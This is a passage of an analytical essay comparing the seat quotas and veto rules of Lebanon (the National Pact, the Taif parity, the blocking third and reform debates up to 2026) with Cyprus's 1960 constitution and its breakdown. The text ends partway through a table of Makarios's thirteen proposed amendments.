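The six-to-five ratio came out of the earlier talks with the Egyptian, British and French go-betweens, and the National Pact of 1943 took its final shape around it, though accounts of Lebanon often treat the two as one thing. The Pact was a verbal understanding between Bechara al-Khoury, a Maronite who became president in September 1943, and Riad al-Solh, the Sunni who became his prime minister. *The Communal Pact of National Identities* (el-Khazen, 1991) describes it as mainly a bargain about Lebanon's place in the world, in which Christians would give up French protection and Muslims would give up union with Syria. Lebanon would be independent with an "Arab face", a phrase from Solh's policy statement of 7 October 1943, the first public expression of the Pact.

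By custom the president is a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia, but this division became fixed only after 1943. The first president, Debbas, was Greek Orthodox. A Sunni, Muhammad al-Jisr, ran for the presidency in 1932 with the support of prominent Maronites, and the French suspended the constitution partly to stop him. Shia, Greek Catholics and Greek Orthodox all still claimed the speakership in the mid-1940s, and in 1946 a Greek Orthodox candidate, Habib Abou Chahla, beat the Shia candidate.

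Population size explains little of why the Sunnis became the Maronites' partners in government and the Shia did not. In 1932 Sunnis were 22.5% of residents and Shia 19.5%. In el-Khazen's account, Maronite and Sunni leaders had clear and opposing programmes for the country, which gave them something to trade, while Shia and Druze leaders mostly wanted recognition and a guaranteed share of office. He also doubts that the two leaders' agreement reflected the views of their communities. In the 1943 election, most voters outside Mount Lebanon chose local notables because of local issues.

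The pact was unwritten, so it had no amendment clause. It also gave citizens less to rally around than the constitutional texts that Elkins and colleagues describe, because each side could later give its own account of what the pact meant. The ratio was its most precise part, and although Spears had offered it as provisional, it outlasted every plan to check it.

### Why nobody repeats the count

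The first demands for a recount came almost at once. In 1946 the Najjada, a Sunni movement, argued for a new census, and Pierre Gemayel, leader of the Christian Phalanges, replied that emigrants who owned property and paid taxes in Lebanon had as much right to be counted as anyone. President Khoury kept postponing the census. His nationality law of that year again required people of Lebanese origin to return for good before they could become citizens, and he declared that the six-to-five ratio was not open to question. In effect he refused both demands. Any new count would have hurt one side or the other, depending on whether it included emigrants, so keeping the existing figures was the only policy both could accept.

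More than one community still benefits from the lack of a new census. Christians avoid an official figure showing how far their share of seats exceeds their share of the population. Sunnis benefit because a census that put the Shia first would strengthen any Shia claim to an office above the speakership. The civil register for 2006 listed 1,336,375 Sunnis and 1,333,233 Shia, a difference of 3,142 people. Shia leaders have the most to gain from a recount on paper, but they too hold their posts under the existing division, and a recount would reopen all of it.

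Few Lebanese who follow politics would learn much from a census. When the Beirut research firm Information International published estimates by sect in 2019, people reacted with shock. Its founder, Jawad Adra, told the Daily Star, in a report republished by Zawya, that anyone who had followed elections over the past fifty years should have known the figures already. One Twitter user asked whether the firm belonged to the Sunni prime minister, Saad Hariri. People can dismiss a private estimate that way, but a government census would be much harder to dismiss. A community that wanted more seats could organise around it, much as citizens in Weingast's model organise around a clear breach of the rules. The lack of a census may help the system mainly by keeping a widely known fact from becoming official.

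### What stands in for a census

The main substitute for a census is the civil register of births, deaths and marriages. *The Population of Lebanon*, a chapter in an atlas of the country, explains that officials usually keep a person's record in the family's place of origin, even if the person lives elsewhere or abroad. The register is therefore closer to a list of citizens than to a count of inhabitants. In 2006 it listed 4.57 million people, of whom about 3.8 million lived in Lebanon. The atlas reports that border figures show 40,000 to 50,000 more Lebanese residents leaving each year than arriving. Official household surveys count residents but provide no information on sect, and many observers do not believe the fall in population they showed between 1997 and 2004.

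Voter lists are the other substitute, and they do record sect, but counting voters by list misclassifies some married women. When a woman marries, the authorities move her registration to her husband's locality, and she votes on the list of his register, although the file still gives her own sect. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), which uses a file of 3.7 million voters, finds that among the seven largest sects, 10.1% of women are on the list of another sect, against 1.5% of men. Most of these mixed marriages are between Christian sects, and many of the women move to Maronite lists. The error therefore distorts the balance among Christians, especially in mixed Christian localities, more than the balance between Christians and Muslims. Voter lists also leave out everyone too young to vote, so they understate the size of communities with more children.

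Researchers can also guess a person's sect from their name and the sect make-up of their locality. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) developed such a method in *ℓBISG* and tested it on Lebanese voters. According to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, the method correctly identifies the sect of 87% of men but only 29% of women who vote on another sect's list. Because it starts from the sect composition of each locality, it carries over any error in the register and cannot replace a census.

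### The estimates and how far they differ

The table compares the 1932 census, the 2006 register as The Monthly reports it, and Information International's estimate for the end of 2018. All figures are percentages.

| Community | 1932, residents | 1932, with all emigrants | 2006 register | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni | 22.5 | 18.6 | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| Shia | 19.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 31.6 |
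| Druze (from 2006 with Alawites) | 6.7 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| All Muslims | 48.7 | 40.4 | 64.6 | 69.4 |
| Maronite | 28.7 | 33.5 | 19.2 | not given |
| Greek Orthodox | 9.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 | not given |
| Greek Catholic | 5.9 | 7.3 | 4.5 | not given |
| Armenian churches | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | not given |
| All Christians | 50.0 | 58.5 | 35.4 | 30.6 |

The 2006 figures come from registration, which is unreliable about residence, and they count about 25,000 people of "other" affiliation as Christians. Information International combined the Interior Ministry's figures for 1932 and 2006 with data from the 2018 election, and assumed that each sect had kept growing as it had in earlier decades. It estimated that there were 5.5 million citizens, 1.3 million of them abroad.

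The Monthly also prints a projection by an actuary, Ibrahim Mhanna, which gives Christians 33.5% in 2016. He and Information International agree almost exactly on the number of Christians, about 1.7 million, but Information International puts the number of Muslims at 3.8 million in 2018, some 350,000 more than Mhanna's growth rate would give. Its figure implies that after 2006 the Muslim population grew 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the Christian population. That gap averaged 1.3 points from 1932 to 2006, and Mhanna's projection uses about 0.8. The average gap would put Christians at about 32% in 2018, so Information International's 30.6% looks a little low and Mhanna's 33% a little high. Both estimates predate the financial collapse of late 2019 and the emigration that followed.

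The 1.3-point gap is enough to reduce the Christian share from 58.5% in 1932, counting emigrants, to 35.4% in 2006. If the gap had been constant, the Christian share of the register would have fallen below the share reserved by the six-to-five ratio by about 1946, and Muslims would have overtaken Christians around 1960. A 1994 government decree added slightly to the decline by naturalising 153,452 people, or 202,527 counting marriages and births. Of the larger group, 78.5% were Muslim. Without them, the Christian share of the 2006 register would have been 36.0%, so the decree accounts for about half a point of the 23-point fall.

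Christians have held half the seats since Taif, and their ratio is now well above 1 on any of these bases. The last two rows exclude the 1.3 million citizens abroad because nobody has published their sects.

| Base | Christian share | Christian ratio | Muslim ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 register | 35.4% | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| Mhanna's projection for 2016 | 33.5% | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| Information International, end of 2018 | 30.6% | 1.63 | 0.72 |
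| Residents in 2018, if a quarter of citizens abroad are Christian | 32.3% | 1.55 | 0.74 |
| Residents in 2018, if half of citizens abroad are Christian | 24.6% | 2.03 | 0.66 |

The Christian ratio was between 0.93 and 1.14 in 1932 and is somewhere between 1.4 and 2.0 now. The ranges do not overlap, so the ratio has risen whichever definition is used. The old argument about emigrants continues, though. Information International thinks that several million people of Lebanese origin may lack citizenship. Adding about 2.1 million Christians from among them, and no Muslims, would make the two communities equal in size again on paper. That number is far-fetched, but it helps to explain why emigrants' nationality and voting rights still cause such bitter disputes.

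The ratio of seats to people also doesn't show who elects the deputies. The political scientist Elizabeth Picard, whom Jaulin cites, called the obsession with demography inane for this reason. She estimated that Christians made up 40% of the population in the 1990s. They held half the seats, but she pointed out that the constituency boundaries of 1992 and 1996 let Muslim voters elect most of the Christian deputies. In her account, those deputies could not act as a blocking minority for the Christians, who had less power than their share of seats implied.

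## How war changed Lebanon's ratio and why reform stopped there

Lebanon's civil war lasted from April 1975 to 1990. The Atlas Institute (2021) puts the toll at more than 100,000 dead and 900,000 displaced. The settlement replaced the ratio of six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones with equal numbers. Annahar's *Lebanon's political formula under strain amid war and institutional deadlock* calls the war a bloody explosion of the sectarian formula, but adds that foreign intervention fuelled it.

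### What drift can explain about 1975

Nobody counted the population in 1975. A rough estimate of the Muslim and Christian shares starts from the 1932 figures, including emigrants, and assumes that the Muslim population grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the Christian one, the average gap between 1932 and the 2006 register.

| Year | Christian share of registered citizens | Christian share of seats | Christian ratio |
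|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 56% | 54.5% | 0.98 |
| 1958 | 51% | 54.5% | 1.08 |
| 1975 | 45% | 54.5% | 1.21 |
| 1989, before the settlement | 41% | 54.5% | 1.34 |
| 1989, after the settlement | 41% | 50% | 1.23 |
| 2006 (actual register) | 35% | 50% | 1.41 |

Assuming a constant gap hides waves of emigration, including those the war caused, and the Christian share of residents was probably lower than the table shows. Given the table's figures, it is still hard to blame demographic drift for the first breakdown, in 1958. President Camille Chamoun, a pro-Western Maronite, faced an armed revolt by opponents who accused him of rigging an election and seeking a second term. Many of them admired the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had just united Egypt with Syria. American marines landed in July, and the army commander, Fuad Chehab, who had kept his troops out of the fighting, became president.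 Chehab moved the civil service towards equal shares for Christians and Muslims, but the parliamentary ratio did not change.

By 1975 there was stronger evidence that the population had drifted from the quotas. Muslims were probably a majority of citizens but had only 45 of the 99 seats. Their leaders demanded "participation", mostly meaning a stronger prime minister, because the Maronite president could appoint and dismiss the Sunni who held that post. The Shia had 19 seats and few senior posts, and many lived in the neglected south and the Bekaa. In 1974 the cleric Musa al-Sadr organised them in the Movement of the Deprived.

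In February 1976, less than a year into the war, President Suleiman Frangieh issued a document, which Syria had helped to broker, offering Christians and Muslims equal seats. Kamal Jumblatt, the Druze leader of an alliance of left-wing and Arab nationalist parties, rejected the offer because he wanted to abolish sectarian seats altogether. The war went on for another fourteen years and ended with much the same offer. If the ratio had been what people were fighting over, Frangieh's offer should have gone a long way towards stopping them. The quota system may still be partly to blame for the war, since Jumblatt's alliance was fighting against it, but the alliance objected to allocating seats by sect at all.

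If demographic drift explained the war, we would also expect Christians to have fought Muslims. That was true of much of the fighting in the first two years, but much less of it afterward. In June 1976 Syria, a mostly Muslim state, sent its army in to save the Christian militias from defeat. In the last years of the war two Shia movements, Amal and Hezbollah, fought each other, and the Maronite general Michel Aoun fought the main Christian militia.

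Armed Palestinian groups explain the war's timing better. A 1969 agreement in Cairo let them operate from Lebanese soil, and after Jordan's army expelled them in 1970 and 1971, their leadership moved to Beirut. On 13 April 1975 Christian gunmen killed more than twenty people on a bus carrying Palestinians through a Beirut suburb, and the war is usually dated from that day. Farid el-Khazen put most weight on the Palestinian armed presence in his book *The Breakdown of the State in Lebanon* (2000). But Jordan had defeated the same groups, while Lebanon's government could not agree to use its army because many Muslim politicians would not send a force with a largely Christian command against Palestinians. The power-sharing system therefore contributed to the war by leaving the state unable to act, and it would have done so at any ratio of seats.

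Outside powers explain the war's length and end better than its beginning. The fighting largely rose and fell with regional powers' interventions and ended when those powers agreed, as would be expected if they were the main cause. Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982, the final agreement came out of talks in Saudi Arabia, and Syrian forces drove out Aoun, the agreement's last major opponent, in October 1990. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, traces the same pattern back to 1958, with foreign disputes dividing the sects and then paralysing the institutions they shared. The Strategist's *Lebanon's ingrained instability* (2024) similarly attributes the country's early stability partly to Beirut staying out of the Arab–Israeli conflict.

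*Backdrop to Civil War* (Salim Nasr, 1978) gives an economic explanation of the war, starting from the concentration of wealth and the migration of poor farmers to the edges of Beirut. Weeks before the bus attack, fishermen in Sidon protested against a company that threatened their livelihood, and a popular local politician, Maarouf Saad, was fatally shot. Some poor Christians and poor Muslims joined the same left-wing parties, as one would expect in a class conflict. But the militias that did most of the fighting recruited by community, so poverty explains where the recruits came from better than it explains whom they fought.

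On this evidence, demographic drift was a background grievance. In the stability condition, s ≥ p − c, the term that changed quickly between 1969 and 1975 was p, the growing side's chance of winning. Palestinian fighters gave Jumblatt's alliance an army that population growth could not have supplied. The years since the war support this view, because the communities have not returned to general war even though the Christian ratio was higher by 2006 than in 1975 or 1989.

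### Parity without a count

Surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 signed the settlement in Taif, Saudi Arabia, on 22 October 1989. According to the *Taif Accord* entry in the Peace Accords Matrix, a database of peace agreements, parliament passed the resulting constitutional amendments on 21 August 1990 and the president signed them a month later.

The agreement, in the English text of UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024), divides seats equally between Christians and Muslims, and then proportionally among the denominations on each side and among districts. It raises the number of deputies from 99 to 108. Under the old ratio, Christians had 54 seats and Muslims had 45. The negotiators reached equality by adding nine Muslim seats, so Christians lost none. They did not base the new split on a census. On the estimate above, a recount would have given Christians about 44 of the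 108 seats.

Parity was therefore another fixed quota, which gave Muslims a larger share of seats than the old one but still did not adjust to population change. Equal seats lowered the Christian ratio from about 1.34 to 1.23, close to its level when the war began, but assuming the same gap in population growth, it was back at 1.34 by about 2000. Lebanese politicians often attribute to Rafik Hariri, the Sunni businessman who led most of the post-war governments, an assurance to Christians that Muslims had "stopped counting". Such a promise to ignore population change is worth more to a shrinking community than any particular percentage.

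A 1992 law raised the total to 128 seats, 64 each for Christians and Muslims. The Muslim seats are not divided as proportionally as the agreement required. Sunnis and Shia have 27 each, and the Druze and Alawites have ten between them. Based on the 2006 register, proportional shares would be 29, 29 and six.

The larger transfer of power was in the executive. Before 1990 the president held executive power. The new rules gave it to the cabinet, which also controls the armed forces. The president may chair cabinet meetings but has no vote. He must consult the deputies and name the prime minister they prefer, and he can send a decree back to the cabinet only once, within 15 days. The speaker, a Shia, also gained power, since deputies now elect him for parliament's whole term. A Maronite still became president, but with much less power. For Muslim politicians who had spent the early 1970s demanding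 participation, these changes mattered more than nine more seats in parliament.

### Articles 22, 24 and 95

The amendments describe parity as temporary. Three articles of the constitution set out what should replace it:

| Article | What it provides | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Equal Christian and Muslim seats until parliament passes an election law free of sectarian restrictions | Every election law since has kept the sectarian seats |
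| 22 | A Senate representing the religious communities, with powers limited to major issues, once voters elect the first non-sectarian parliament | No Senate exists |
| 95 | A national council, chaired by the president, to plan the end of political sectarianism in phases; until then, top civil service posts are split equally and other public jobs go by merit | Parties still share out jobs well below the top grade |

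Taif gave the militias six months to hand over their weapons, and gave Syria two years to help the government spread its authority before pulling troops back. It called for a "phased plan" to end sectarianism but set no date. It also assigned the plan to a council that includes the president, the prime minister and the speaker, each of whom owes his post to the sectarian custom the council is meant to abolish.

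Parity also makes it harder to replace the quotas. Under Article 24, an ordinary law could introduce non-sectarian elections, but if deputies voted along communal lines, the 64 Muslims could not outvote the 64 Christians. The bill would also need the support of two-thirds of the cabinet, as all election laws do. Cabinets are by custom half Christian, so in a cabinet of 24, the bill would need four Christian votes even if all twelve Muslim ministers supported it.

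Adjusting the quota is harder still. Replacing the equal split between Christians and Muslims with another sectarian formula, such as thirds for Christians, Sunnis and Shia, would take a constitutional amendment and the votes of 86 deputies, so any 43 can block it. Christians now hold 64 seats, enough to block an amendment by themselves. If seats followed the 2018 population estimate, they would have about 39, which is too few. The constitution thus makes it formally easier to abolish sectarian seats than to change how they are divided, and Lebanon has done neither.

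The order of the steps makes agreement less likely. The Senate is supposed to reassure the communities, but it is created only when voters elect a parliament without quotas. Christians, a shrinking community, would have to give up half the seats in a chamber with full powers for seats in one whose powers, seat allocation and voting rules are not settled. Annahar's *Lebanon's unimplemented Senate* describes the purpose as moving the sectarian quota from one house to the other, and the Senate could work that way. But the value of the exchange for Christians depends on rules that a future majority would help write.

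Reform could have stalled without bad faith, but there was also plenty of self-interest. Leaders who distribute jobs to their own sect have little reason to end the practice, and Syria, whose army stayed until 2005, benefited from arbitrating between them. Annahar's *The Lebanese constitution* defends temporary sectarian seats as positive discrimination that prevents permanent exclusion, but blames patronage for the misuse of Article 95. More than three decades on, the transition has no visible end. The Peace Accords Matrix gave the Taif Agreement an overall implementation score of 59.26 out of 100 after ten years.

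### A third of the cabinet

When political strength shifted after Taif, the parties fought over cabinet seats instead of parliamentary ones. Major decisions need two-thirds of the ministers, and the government falls if it loses more than a third of them. A bloc with just over a third can therefore stop any major decision and bring the government down by resigning. The Lebanese call this share the blocking third.

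In 2006 Hezbollah, by then the strongest Shia party and an armed force backed by Iran, demanded that share. MERIP, a magazine of Middle East research, reported that Hezbollah and Amal held five posts in Prime Minister Fouad Siniora's cabinet of 24 and wanted a third. Siniora refused because it would make decisions impossible. The Shia ministers walked out in November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hezbollah, allies quit Lebanon Cabinet posts* (2006). Bringing down the government would have taken nine ministers, more than they had. They argued that a cabinet without any Shia broke the principle, written into Taif, that no authority violating coexistence is legitimate. The clause gives no number, so each side could apply it as it liked.

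The deadlock lasted eighteen months and left the presidency vacant from November 2007. In May 2008 the cabinet moved against Hezbollah's private telephone network, and the group's fighters took over much of west Beirut. Party leaders then met in Qatar. The *Doha Agreement 'On the Results of the Lebanese National Dialogue Conference'* (PA-X, 2008) gives sixteen of thirty ministers to the majority, eleven to the opposition and three to the president. Sixteen votes were enough for ordinary decisions, but major ones needed two-thirds, and the majority and the president's ministers together were one vote short. *At last, Lebanese factions reach agreement* (Dakiki, 2008) describes the opposition's eleven seats as a veto over any government decision, but they could block only major ones.

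New Lines Magazine's *From Belfast to Beirut a Tale of Elusive Peace* says that Doha rebalanced power to reflect the growing influence of the Shia. That influence came from Hezbollah having an army, which the Sunni parties lacked, and not from growing numbers. Sunnis and Shia were almost exactly equal on the 2006 register, and Doha did not change the Shia share of seats. The veto agreed at Doha also went to a coalition rather than a sect, because Hezbollah's chief ally was Michel Aoun's mainly Christian party.

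At Doha, both sides left parity alone and bargained over who would elect the Christian half of parliament. They made the *caza*, a small district, the electoral unit, although Taif had specified the larger governorate. In small districts more Christian deputies depend on Christian voters, which addresses Picard's complaint about the boundaries of the 1990s.

All the parties at Doha also promised not to resign from the government or obstruct it. MERIP reported that forming the new cabinet took six weeks and deepened the polarisation. But in January 2011 ten opposition ministers resigned from the next unity government, along with an eleventh from the president's share. The government fell because more than a third of its thirty ministers had resigned.

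### Reform in a year of war

Nawaf Salam, a jurist who became prime minister in February 2025, had written against the sectarian system since the 1980s (Lagos Aguilar, *Du confessionnel au citoyen*, 2026). In a speech on 20 February 2026, he called for a Senate to represent the religious communities and a parliament elected without quotas. He complained that posts in the administration were shared out by sect "even to the lowest ranks" (L'Orient Today, *Salam calls for establishment of Senate and Parliament 'free from sectarian constraints'*, 2026). He added that draft laws for the Senate existed but had not received the attention they deserved. LBCI, a Lebanese broadcaster, reported that he wanted Article 95 applied in full, without selective readings.

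Ten days later Hezbollah attacked Israel in response to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, and Israel began heavy strikes on Lebanon. On 2 March the government demanded an end to Hezbollah's military activities. On 9 March parliament, which Article 95 charges with reforming itself, extended its own term by two years, with 76 deputies in favour, 41 against and 4 abstaining. This moved the elections due in May 2026 to 2028. Parliament had already postponed elections twice between 2013 and 2014 and again in 2017 (AFP, 2026). AFP also quoted a diplomatic source who said that Hezbollah's opponents had wanted a delay even before the war, with American encouragement.

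The delay also postponed a dispute over how emigrants vote. The 2017 election law adds six seats for Lebanese abroad to the 128 at home. Parliament suspended that provision for the 2018 and 2022 elections, and emigrants voted for candidates in their home districts. Hezbollah and Amal wanted the six seats to take effect in 2026. Their opponents, who had done well among emigrants in 2022, wanted the home-district vote to continue. Hezbollah objects that it cannot campaign openly in the many Western countries that list it as a terrorist organisation. In the 1930s and 1940s, counting emigrants could change how many seats each community had. Now that parity is fixed, emigrants' votes still matter a great deal in the contest over Hezbollah, but they can change only which Christians and which Muslims win. The six extra seats would also be split, three for Christians and three for Muslims.

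Since then the argument over Taif has turned to which parts should come first. On 7 October 2026, at a ceremony for the constitution's centenary, Salam said the agreement had not separated political reform from dissolving the militias, according to Naharnet's *Salam says decisions of war and peace can't be taken outside state* (2026). On 27 November, Libnanews' *Taif Agreement* (2026) reports, the Shia mufti Ahmad Kabalan called for full implementation and singled out a parliament elected without sectarian shares. The same day another senior Shia cleric, Ali al-Khatib, tied the question of weapons to Israel's withdrawal and the protection of people in the south. Michel Moawad, a Maronite deputy, wanted the government to carry out its existing decisions on arms. None of the three proposed a timetable that the others had accepted.

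The Taif Agreement makes neither disarmament nor Israeli withdrawal a condition of the other. It covers withdrawal in a separate chapter and orders all militias to disband, with no exception for Hezbollah, as Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* (2026) pointed out after the Hezbollah politician Mohammad Fneich defended the agreement on 30 November. But according to Libnanews' *Lebanon-Israel Framework Agreement*, politicians long treated the chapter on Israeli occupation as grounds for letting Hezbollah keep its weapons.

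Samy Gemayel, who leads the Kataeb, the Christian party also known as the Phalanges, wants the issue of illegal weapons settled before any reform. *Gemayel Warns Against Rushing Constitutional Changes Without Addressing Core Issues*, an article on the party's own site, reports that he told a Justice Ministry meeting on Article 95 that free dialogue was impossible while those weapons remained. He also called "demographic and existential anxieties" a taboo subject. His position makes sense for a shrinking community, because if Christians gave up their seats while Hezbollah kept its arms, they would have neither votes nor force. Hezbollah's supporters fear that a disarmed Shia community would be left with 27 of 128 seats and a promise of reform. Each side wants the other to go first, and nobody outside Lebanon is offering to guarantee that the second side would then do its part.

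### Coexistence and paralysis

The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that many credit power-sharing with keeping Lebanon from becoming a failed state, though it also blamed rigid sectarian representation for weakening the state. Bahout wrote *The Unraveling of Lebanon's Taif Agreement* when the country had no president and a paralysed parliament, but found that many Lebanese still thought their system the least bad option compared with their neighbours'. That was a reasonable view with Syria at war next door.

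The peace before 2005 is weak evidence that parity prevents war, because a Syrian army was in the country to keep the peace. The years since are a fairer test. Lebanon has been through Hariri's assassination, the 2008 fighting, a financial collapse and three wars between Hezbollah and Israel without returning to general communal war. Parity may be part of the reason, but so may memories of the last war and the fact that Hezbollah was so much stronger than any domestic rival that nobody wished to fight it.

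The Baker Institute's *Lebanon* describes a system in which Sunni, Shia and Maronite leaders must agree before parliament can elect a president, a policy can pass or an official can take office. Two-thirds of deputies must attend a presidential election, so 43 absentees can prevent one. The presidency was vacant for about five of the seventeen years between November 2007 and January 2025. Fakhoury (2019), in *Power-sharing after the arab spring*, finds that the system is prone to deadlock, depends on outside powers and responds poorly to popular demands. El Amiouni (2026), in *Lebanon's Sectarian Power-Sharing system*, says that Taif institutionalised the paralysis. The Policy Initiative, a Beirut think tank, expects change only when the system runs out of the resources that sustain it. The collapse that began in 2019 tested that prediction severely, but the sectarian seats survived.

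The quota and the vetoes have had different effects, though critics and defenders often treat them as one system. Most of the paralysis came from the two-thirds rules and the walkouts, which coalitions of Christians and Muslims used. A parliament with seats in exact proportion to population would have had the same vacancies under the same quorum. The population has moved further from parity every year since 1989, but neither of the two blocs that have fought over the state since 2005 has made changing the ratio a condition of peace.

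## Cyprus and the joining of extra seats to vetoes

Cyprus acquired both its ratio of seats and its rules for blocking decisions at independence on 16 August 1960, whereas Lebanon's developed separately over decades. The two Cypriot communities stopped governing together a little over three years later.

Most Cypriots speak Greek and belong to the Orthodox Church, and the largest minority is Turkish-speaking and Muslim. In the 1950s Greek Cypriots revolted against British rule, seeking *enosis*, or union with Greece, more than a state of their own. Turkish Cypriots feared what the majority would do once the British left, and from 1956 their leaders also demanded self-determination, which would probably have led to *taksim*, or partition. Papastylianos recounts in *The role of "smallness" in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963* (2026) that the Greek and Turkish foreign ministers negotiated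 a settlement in secret, with no Cypriots present. The two prime ministers approved it at Zurich in February 1959. Archbishop Makarios, for the Greek Cypriots, and Fazil Küçük, for the Turkish Cypriots, accepted it in London the same month. A joint commission then drafted the constitution, but it had to follow the Zurich points exactly.

### What the 1960 constitution promised

In the 1960 census, 77% of the population were Greek Cypriots and 18.3% were Turkish Cypriots, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*, from a Library of Congress series. The table compares these shares with those in the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Cyprus's Constitution of 1960 with Amendments through 2013* (2018).

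| What the constitution divided | Turkish Cypriot share | Turkish Cypriot ratio | Greek Cypriot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | 15 of 50 seats | 1.64 | 0.91 |
| Council of Ministers | 3 of 10 posts | 1.64 | 0.91 |
| Civil service | 30% | 1.64 | 0.91 |
| Police and gendarmerie, after a transition | 30% | 1.64 | 0.91 |
| Army of 2,000 | 40% | 2.19 | 0.78 |
| Minimum state grant to the communal chambers | £400,000 of £2 million | 1.09 | 1.04 |

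The two elected communal chambers ran their communities' schools and religious affairs, and the negotiators divided the money for them roughly by population. Turkish Cypriots received more than their population share of House seats, public jobs and posts in the security forces. According to Country Studies, a proportional House would have had 40 Greek Cypriots and 10 Turkish Cypriots. Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics had to join one community or the other, and all three chose the Greek one. Adding everybody outside the two main communities to the Greek side would lower the ratio of its share of House seats to its share of the population to 0.86.

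The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each community elected its own. Either could veto any law or cabinet decision on foreign affairs, defence or security, except on joining international organisations and alliances to which both Greece and Turkey belonged. Nobody could override the veto. On other matters they could only send a decision back to the House or the cabinet, which could insist on it. Either could also challenge a law as discriminatory before the Supreme Constitutional Court, which had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a foreign president. A challenge suspended the law until the court ruled.

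In the House, a simple majority could pass most laws. Taxes, changes to the electoral law and laws on municipalities also needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and the Turkish Cypriot deputies who voted. If everyone voted, eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax that the other 42 deputies supported.

The five extra seats added almost nothing to this power, because the separate-majority rule would have protected 10 deputies just as well as it protected 15. The extra seats could matter on ordinary laws, where 15 Turkish Cypriots needed 11 Greek Cypriot allies to win a vote and 10 would have needed 16. But Greek Cypriot deputies rarely split in a way that gave Turkish Cypriots a choice of allies. Papastylianos traces this partly to the colonial electoral law, which the new state kept. Whichever Greek Cypriot candidates got the most votes in a constituency took all its Greek Cypriot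 seats, so one alliance could win everywhere. Makarios's supporters and AKEL, the communist party, also made an electoral pact.

Article 62 made the 70:30 division of seats "independent of any statistical data". The negotiators at Zurich thus made any future census irrelevant to the ratio, whereas Lebanese politicians kept theirs by avoiding a census. An annex lists that phrase among the "basic articles" that nobody may amend, along with the vetoes, the separate majorities, the quotas for jobs and soldiers, and the article that forbids amendment. Changing anything else required two-thirds of each community's deputies, so six Turkish Cypriot deputies could block it.

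Britain, Greece and Turkey became guarantors. Article IV, reproduced in the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty of Guarantee* (2024), obliged them to consult one another if anyone broke the treaty. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to act alone, "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. According to UN Peacemaker's *Treaty of Guarantee*, the parties also promised not to promote the partition of Cyprus or its union with another state. On the same day, Greece, Turkey and Cyprus signed a separate defence pact under which Greece and Turkey stationed troops on the island (United Nations, *Treaty of Alliance*, 1961).

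### Four quarrels, 1960–1963

Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown* identifies the civil service as the leading cause of disagreement. Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was not enforcing the 70:30 rule, and Greek Cypriots thought the rule discriminated against them. The constitution required the ratio in all grades "so far as this will be practically possible", and both sides could cite this wording. A commission of seven Greek Cypriots and three Turkish Cypriots allocated the posts. It needed at least two Turkish Cypriot votes to decide which community should get a vacancy, and the Constitutional Court decided if the commission could not.

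Even willing officials would have struggled to reach the quota quickly. Suppose a service has 1,000 staff, 200 of them Turkish Cypriots, and each community loses 5% of its staff every year. If 30% of new recruits are Turkish Cypriots, their share rises only to 24% after ten years. If every vacancy goes to a Turkish Cypriot, the share reaches 30% in the third year, but the service hires no Greek Cypriots in the meantime. The same rule can therefore seem unfair both to a community that expects its promised share soon and to one that expects fair competition for each vacancy.

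The dispute over the army was about how to mix the soldiers. Makarios wanted full integration. Küçük accepted mixed battalions but insisted that each company within them come from one community. The constitution did not settle this, although it said that forces stationed in areas inhabited almost entirely by one community should belong to that community. On 20 October 1961 Küçük vetoed the integrated force, the only time he used his veto. Makarios then said that the country could not afford an army, and planning stopped. The army quota, which had the highest ratio in the constitution (2.2), was therefore never applied. Both communities meanwhile formed paramilitary groups, which had no quotas.

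The colonial tax laws were due to lapse on 31 December 1960 unless the House replaced them, and a new tax law needed separate majorities of Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot deputies. Turkish Cypriot deputies withheld their votes on income tax, partly to press for the jobs and municipalities their community had been promised. Country Studies reports that this seriously limited government revenue. The tax vote was their strongest means of pressure, since the seven Greek Cypriot ministers could always outvote the three Turkish Cypriot ministers, and a simple majority of the House could pass ordinary laws without Turkish Cypriot votes.

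The constitution also called for separate Turkish Cypriot municipalities in the five largest towns, but the House never passed the necessary law. Greek Cypriots thought separate municipalities would lead to partition, and Turkish Cypriots saw the delay as proof that the other side wanted to erase them as a community. At the end of 1962 the old municipal laws expired, the Turkish Communal Chamber passed a municipal law of its own, and the government tried to run the towns through appointed boards. In April 1963 the Constitutional Court ruled against both measures. Its president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, resigned the next month, leaving the state without a neutral arbiter.

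### The thirteen points and the end of joint government

On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments to the constitution. He argued that it obstructed the state, conflicted with accepted democratic principles and was driving the communities apart. The table compares each proposal with the amendment rules.

| Makarios's proposal | Lawful way to do it |
|---|---|
| Abolish the vetoes of the president and vice-president | None |
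| Let the vice-president deputise for an absent president | None |
| Have the whole House elect its president and vice-president | Two-thirds of each community's deputies |
| Let the vice-president of the House deputise for its president | Two-thirds of each community's deputies |
| Abolish separate majorities | None |
| Unify the municipalities | A joint review by the president and vice-president, due within four years of independence |
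| Unify the courts | None |
| Merge the police and gendarmerie | None |
| Let ordinary law set the size of the forces | None |
| Bring Turkish Cypriot shares of public jobs and the forces into line with population | None |
| Cut the Public Service Commission from ten members to five | Two-thirds of each community's deputies |
| Let the commission decide by simple majority | Two-thirds of each community's deputies |
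| Abolish the Greek Communal Chamber | None |

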